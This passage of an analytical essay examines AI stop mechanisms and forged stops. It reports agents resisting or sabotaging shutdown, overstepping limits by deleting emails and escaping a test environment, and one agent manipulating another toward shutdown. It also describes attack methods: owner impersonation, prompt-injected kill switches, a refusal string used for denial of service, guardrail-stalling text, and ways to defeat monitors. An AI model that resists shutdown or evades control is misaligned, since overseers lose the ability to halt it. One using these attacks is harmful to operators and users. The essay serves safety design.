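The other damage is better documented. On the impostor's orders, Ash overwrote the files that held its memory and instructions. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026), a record of the agents' edits, shows two complete rewrites of the memory file ten minutes apart on 11 February, after which Ash's name was "Amber". Ash regained its old name only in a separate recovery session. The impostor also reassigned administrative access, which might have led Ash to reject later stop orders from the real Chris. In a similar case, the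 Saga crane controller ignored its original handset once an attacker had paired another.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's permanent instructions. This would be safer than a crane's pairing code, because a stranger who knows the ID still can't send messages from the owner's account. But the agents in the experiment could edit their own instructions, so an impostor whom Ash had already accepted could have told it to replace the ID.

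### Persuading an agent to stop

An attacker may not even need a false name to get a stop order accepted. Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, dismissed every remedy Ash offered, and finally demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed, although the researcher had no authority over it. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to ignore messages, so it kept answering whenever someone new addressed it. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* adds that only an administrator could have removed it from the server. After more than an hour, the real owner told Ash to stay, and it complied at once.

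Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "security test day", on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. According to the web version, Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. Shapira and colleagues report the attempt to shut Flux down but do not report that it worked.

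These cases all involve one agent, which ran on the language model Kimi K2.5. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases show that such attacks can work, but they don't show how often.

Two agents running on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted another trick. A researcher emailed them, claimed to be their owner, and told them to stop listening to the owner's Discord account because a thief had taken it over. Both agents refused and asked the Discord account to confirm that it was genuine. They also rejected other proof the researcher offered, such as a photograph. The story was false, so refusing was correct, but a thief using the account would also have said it was genuine. If the story had been true, the real owner could not have stopped the agents by email, and they would have kept obeying the thief.

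### Web pages that halt agents

A stop order can also be hidden in a web page. Agents that browse the web sometimes follow instructions in the pages they read, a weakness called prompt injection. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tried to use this weakness to halt agents that were carrying out harmful tasks, such as collecting people's personal data, by placing text on test websites. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5, which lacked the usual safety training.

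The team compared four kinds of text:

- a direct command to stop;
- a legal warning that cited real computer-crime laws;
- a string of characters that software had optimised on another model to make it refuse;
- AutoGuard, the result of an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

They measured how often an agent halted as soon as it encountered the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused the task on its own. They also showed the same texts to GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

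| Text on the page | Immediate halts on harmful tasks, average of all agents | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

Halt rates varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of the runs on a Grok-4.3 agent that could also process images. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 but only 9% for Gemma4. When the operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such text, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%.

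The results for harmless tasks matter most for forged stops. The optimised string in Lee and colleagues' kill switch halted GPT-5.2 agents in only about 6% of harmful runs, yet it cut the share of harmless tasks they completed by 30 percentage points. It must have made many of those tasks fail without halting the agent, so Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that "it stops whatever agent reads it". But for someone who wants to disrupt a company's agents, a failed task may be as useful as a halt.

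Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as a product review or a shared document, may therefore be able to stop the agent. The same text works much less well against a criminal's agent, because the criminal can tell it to ignore the text. Training models to resist planted instructions would make stops harder to forge, but would also weaken kill switches that rely on planted text.

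The tests covered only agents that browse the web, and the team ran each combination once. The text was always on the second page an agent opened, but a real agent might never visit that page or might discard the part containing the text. The halt rates are therefore upper limits on how often the same texts would stop agents in practice.

### A published string that made Claude refuse

Until spring 2026, a published string could halt an agent running on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's help page *handle streaming refusals* provides the string so that developers can test how their programs respond when the model refuses a request. The string contains no secret, so it worked for anyone who copied it, just as Poland's radio stop signal works for anyone who can play the tones.

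One blogger put the string on every page of a site to deter automated reading, and Claude's chat then paused when the blogger asked about a page. Frichette reports in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string has also turned up in malware, presumably to keep Claude from analysing the code. Frichette also reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

Unlike a stopped train, an agent halted by a forged stop of this kind can be hard to notice. Olejnik, the researcher whom Schneier quoted on the Polish trains, warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the record of the refusal can look like a normal finish unless the surrounding program treats it as an error. If the agent's job is to audit another system, the audit ends before it has collected any evidence and may be mistaken for one that found nothing wrong.

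### Stalling the safeguard or setting it off

Many agents have a guardrail, often a second language model, that checks each action before the agent carries it out. An attacker who keeps the guardrail busy can halt the agent without sending a stop order.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, slowed down guardrails with text that imitates the guardrail's own safety checklist. The guardrail works through the extra items as if they were part of its task. The team developed the text on one model and tried it on eight others, where it made the guardrails generate 13 to 63 times as much output as usual. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models produced at most 1.2 times the usual output, because they relied on puzzles and other distractions that a guardrail mostly ignores.

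In complete systems, the longest delays ranged from 18 times the normal time for an agent that operates a desktop computer to 148 times for a group of agents working together. At 148 times the normal time, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. When several agents share a guardrail, one poisoned document can delay all of them.

A time limit on the guardrail creates the same choice as a lost heartbeat. If the agent goes ahead when the time runs out, the attacker has bypassed the guardrail, but if it waits or gives up, the attacker has forced a needless stop. Zhou and colleagues also found that a more capable guardrail can take even longer, because it follows the planted checklist more closely.

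An older method sets off false alarms instead. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attacker who hides text in a template that the user's software adds to each request. The text causes the safeguard to classify harmless requests as dangerous, so the service rejects most of what the user sends. The user doesn't know about the hidden text and may well blame the service, much as a crane's owner may blame the controller when forged signals repeatedly stop the crane.

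*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports experiments with such attacks on local computers, not on any public service. Users can end the attack by finding the text in their settings and deleting it. The paper recommends that developers test how often their safeguards raise false alarms. This is good advice because a safeguard that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed dangers.

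### The agent that kept deleting emails

In another case from February 2026, an agent kept working after its user told it to stop. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to sort her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking. Yue posted, "I couldn't stop it from my phone" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she had to run to the computer the agent was working on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records the case as an AI incident, but all the accounts seem to rely on Yue's post and her screenshots of the ignored commands.

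Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue blamed compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's text limit and can lose instructions. This could explain why the agent began deleting without confirmation, but it does not explain well why the agent ignored stop commands that Yue had only just sent.

OpenClaw's code suggests a simpler cause. OpenClaw looks for certain stop words in the user's messages. Its *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the code, shows that the earlier tests covered only single words, such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". AI Productivity's *Meta's AI Safety Director Couldn't Stop a Rogue Agent* gives Yue's commands as "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the program recognised only single words, "stop" alone might have worked, but all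 three commands would have passed to the model as ordinary messages, which it may not have processed until it had finished what it was doing.

Shortly after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognises "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Two of Yue's reported commands are on the new list, so her case probably prompted the change, though the release notes don't mention her.

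The new version still accepts a stop message only if it is a listed phrase and nothing else. This prevents a remark like "stop by the shop on the way" from halting the agent, but a user who types "stop, you're deleting everything" may still get no response. Under ISO's standard for emergency stops, stopping should take a single action that needs no thought, and having to remember the right phrase in a panic falls well short of that.

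Nobody knows how common either kind of failure is. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody and nothing stopped the system. That figure doesn't measure how many people tried to stop a system and failed. It is even less useful for estimating how common forged stops are, because an agent that halts without cause may do no harm that anyone would report, and its owner may mistake the halt for an ordinary crash.

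## What do these cases imply for stop channels in AI systems?

The cases suggest that an AI system should be easy to stop and hard to restart, and that the more a stop signal would halt, the more proof it should require that the signal is genuine. Both points are inferences, since most of the attacks were on trains, cranes, plants and grids.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI can centrally stop the research jobs that use its most advanced models, such as training runs and tests. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. A job gets output from a model by sending requests to the servers that run it. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next sends a request, the servers check whether it still has permission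 to run and refuse the request if it doesn't. The delay arises because the servers store recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it recovers. Services for customers have their own emergency procedures.

Those 35 seconds cover only the halt, which is the last step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the job unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause could therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble,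 about a hundred times as long as the halt takes.

Some stops no longer require staff to act. 凤凰网 reports that the monitors can pause a job directly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

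A monitor that triggers a halt in an AI system does the job of a pressure sensor in a chemical plant. If it misses the danger, the halt doesn't happen. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

凤凰网's report explains how the servers check a job's permission, but not how Control Room checks that a stop order is genuine. OpenAI's August post doesn't explain how staff prove their identity when they pause a job. Companies have good reason to keep such details private, so the checks may exist even though neither source describes them.

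### What laws and bills require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Perez points out that the system's supplier must build this capability, but that the rule doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. A designer needs to know who may order a halt before building a stop channel that can authenticate that person.

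In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a device. A law on stopping has to settle what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again.

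The proposed U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further than Article 14. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and Congress had not enacted it when Perez wrote in October. It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the system's output, cut off users and shut the system down.

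After certain incidents, such as a loss of control, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop. The company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill has no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. It lists interference with a "lawful instruction" to shut down as an incident. Resisting a forged order would therefore not count as an incident under that clause, but the company or the system would first have to recognise the forgery.

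### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If the licence expires regularly, a government can stop a dangerous system by refusing to renew it, without sending a stop order. This removes the need to authenticate stop orders, but the chip must verify each licence, because a forged one would keep it running.

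Axios reports that versions of controls built into chips exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives these controls its lowest readiness rating, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. It gives its highest rating to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for the centre's chips. The two accounts are compatible if existing chips can check a licence but can't withstand an owner determined to bypass the check. A data-centre switch avoids that technical problem, but whoever runs the building may refuse to use it.

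### Who gave the order?

A correctly formed message doesn't show that its sender has authority. Anyone can compute the checksum on an American train-brake message, and the agent Ash accepted a stranger as its owner after the stranger copied the owner's display name. An AI company should therefore accept a major stop order only if it carries something an impostor can't forge, such as a digital signature.

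A government order raises the same problem, because it may reach the company by email or phone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. That order was genuine, but a convincing forgery could have had the same effect.

The simplest defence is to call the issuing office back on a number the company already has. The Kill Switch Act's wording, "as soon as practicable", would probably leave time for a call. The confirmation the bill requires would also expose a forgery, since the Secretary would receive confirmation of an order nobody in the department had issued, but the service would be down by then.

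### When an attacker controls the console

Signing stop commands doesn't help if an attacker takes over a laboratory's halt console, the way attackers in Ukraine took over power companies' control software and used it to open breakers.

The damage from a forged stop depends on how much one console can halt. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the agent's credentials. Most staff who supervise agents need only the smaller stops. If a company restricts the account-wide stop to a few people on separate devices, someone who steals another employee's login can halt one agent but not the whole account.

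It would be worse if the attacker used the console to give a stopped job permission to run again. Control Room's default refusal might not help, because the system would appear to be working normally. An independent check would help, such as a meter on the servers that shows whether the job has actually stopped. The Kill Switch Act provides for similar checks in its inspections after a stop.

An attacker can also force stops without touching the console, by setting off false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's staff can clear five alerts in half an hour and an attacker triggers twenty. Under the August rule, staff should pause the remaining fifteen jobs, even though they are harmless. Pausing is still the right default for research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and money, but repeated false alarms would pressure the company to make its monitors less sensitive.

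### Keeping the halt out of the model's reach

A model should not be able to change the mechanism that stops it. The stop button on the tested factory robot had its own wiring, but the intruders at the Saudi refinery could put their code inside the safety controllers.

Telling a model to accept shutdown is a poor substitute for this separation. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's.

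Perez notes that a model's output does nothing until another program carries it out. People can therefore stop an agent by closing its accounts, cutting its connections or refusing its requests, whatever the model writes. In Control Room, for example, the servers refuse the job.

However, the separation has to withstand a skilled attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added barriers meant to stop any single break-in from giving a job unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It also expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

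That plan could undermine the separation. A model that maintained the halt's software would have legitimate access to it, like the engineering workstation that the intruders used to reach the refinery's controllers. If the same model also ran the jobs that the halt is meant to stop, one flaw in the model could affect both the jobs and the halt. OpenAI's reason for using models is that safeguards must keep up with what they guard against. That reason is convincing for finding software flaws, but a list of stopped jobs and a program that checks it should be small enough for people to maintain.

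### When permission runs out

Someone who disabled Control Room would halt OpenAI's research, just as a jammer halts a machine that relies on a heartbeat.

Suppose that the servers store each permission for 35 seconds, and that the jobs send requests constantly and renew at evenly spread times. During a 7-second outage of Control Room, the permissions of some jobs would run out:

7 ÷ 35 = 20% of jobs.

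An outage of 35 seconds would stop them all. Checking every request would make genuine stops immediate, but then even a one-second outage would interrupt everything. OpenAI wants the halt to be immediate, so it will need a Control Room that is more reliable as well as faster.

Licensed chips involve the same trade-off over longer periods. With a 30-day licence, a decision not to renew takes effect after 15 days on average, which is too slow for an emergency. With a one-hour licence, the average is half an hour, but an attacker who blocks renewals for an hour can stop every chip that depends on the same licensing office. If any of several independent offices could renew a licence, such an outage would be less likely, but an attacker could keep a dangerous system running by deceiving or taking over just one of them.

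### Stopping and restarting

A restart should require stronger proof than a stop, because a false restart can bring back the danger that prompted the stop. Europe's railways follow this rule, but the tested crane controllers did not. The railways require an authentication code to cancel an emergency stop but not to order one.

Restarting an AI system requires proof that the fault is gone, as well as proof of who ordered the restart. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators grounded in 2019 after two crashes. They set no date for its return, and each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. Similarly, Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards.

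The Kill Switch Act sets no conditions for restarting a system. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the stop would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail and the system would stay off. Such an appeal is a poor substitute for testing whether the system is safe to run.

Restarts can also happen by accident. When Control Room recovers from an outage, jobs that halted only because of the outage can reasonably resume, but any job that somebody deliberately stopped must stay off. The list of stopped jobs therefore has to survive the outage. Otherwise an attacker could release every stopped job by crashing the system and letting it restart with an empty list. 凤凰网's report doesn't cover this.

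### How far should an open stop reach?

The rule about restarts doesn't determine how little proof a stop may require. Poland could tolerate an unauthenticated stop signal partly because each forger could reach only nearby trains. If an online stop had no check, anyone with internet access could trigger it from anywhere in the world.

Suppose a service has 300 million users and a public button that halts it for everyone. If one user in a million pressed it without cause each day, the service would stop 300 times a day, or about every five minutes. If the button stopped only that user's own session, the same people would interrupt 300 sessions a day without affecting anyone else.

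Perez's history of stops gives good reasons to keep the smaller stops simple and open. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. After the death at the station near Boston, the transit authority there reminded riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

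London's Metropolitan Railway let many of its workers stop trains. Its 1898 rules required drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry small explosive charges that they could fix to the rails as a danger signal. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. A forger could have used the same charges, but only on one stretch of track at a time.

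Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. If stopping the oven required a login, the child couldn't do it. The oven needs a physical button that cuts its power, which a stranger can't press remotely.

For stops with wider effects, a company can let many people raise the alarm but only a few order the stop. Under California's oil refinery rules, for example, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. Modern trains also separate the two steps in some situations. A passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get out.

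People who raise an alarm also need a response. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky train pulled the alarm, saw little response, and climbed out onto the track. An AI user who presses "stop" and sees the agent keep working may also do something drastic, such as cutting the power halfway through a bank transfer.

These levels of proof would fit the cases, though they are a suggestion and not an existing standard:

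| What the stop halts | Who can order it | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| A device in the room | Anyone present | None; a physical button |
| One user's agent | That user | The existing login, with no extra step |
| One research job | A monitor or any employee on the project | The monitor's key or a work login |
| A whole service | A few named people | A key on a separate device |

At each level, a restart should require at least one more proof than the stop. In the last row, a lost key could block a genuine stop. Switches inside the data centres would be a backup that doesn't need the key, but staff would have to reach every site that runs the service.

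### Where the comparison breaks

An AI service may have no clear safe state. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restore the water supply. A halted agent may also leave scheduled tasks and half-finished trades that someone has to deal with separately.

A stopped machine can still become dangerous. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down a parked locomotive after a fire. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A hospital or power company that depends on an AI system needs a fallback that keeps working when the AI stops. The Kill Switch Act mentions switching to a backup or an earlier version, but an earlier version may run on the same halted servers.

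An AI system may also act against its own stop, which Perez considers the main difference from older machines. Malware narrows that difference. Triton also worked against a safety system from the inside, so the defences against compromised software still apply. But people wrote Triton for one type of controller, whereas a capable model could look for weaknesses by itself. It could also forge stops. If it used one to halt its own monitor, it would block every later stop that depended on that monitor, so a job should halt when its monitor stops responding.

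It is unclear how often a model would try any of this. The 97% comes from a test in which a shutdown would keep the model from finishing its task. Perez also cites a study that used realistic, harmless situations, where models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases. Neither figure gives the rate in everyday use.

Finally, an AI system can run in many places at once, and the people who notice the danger may not control any of them. Hugging Face stopped the July attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only four days later. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain a stop at every site where somebody can halt an agent, and a public emergency power over the infrastructure that agents use. This would help with systems that companies host, but much less with a model that anyone can download, because each new owner can run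 a copy without the developer's stop mechanism. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues consider limits on the release of dangerous models essential to most plans for a wider halt.
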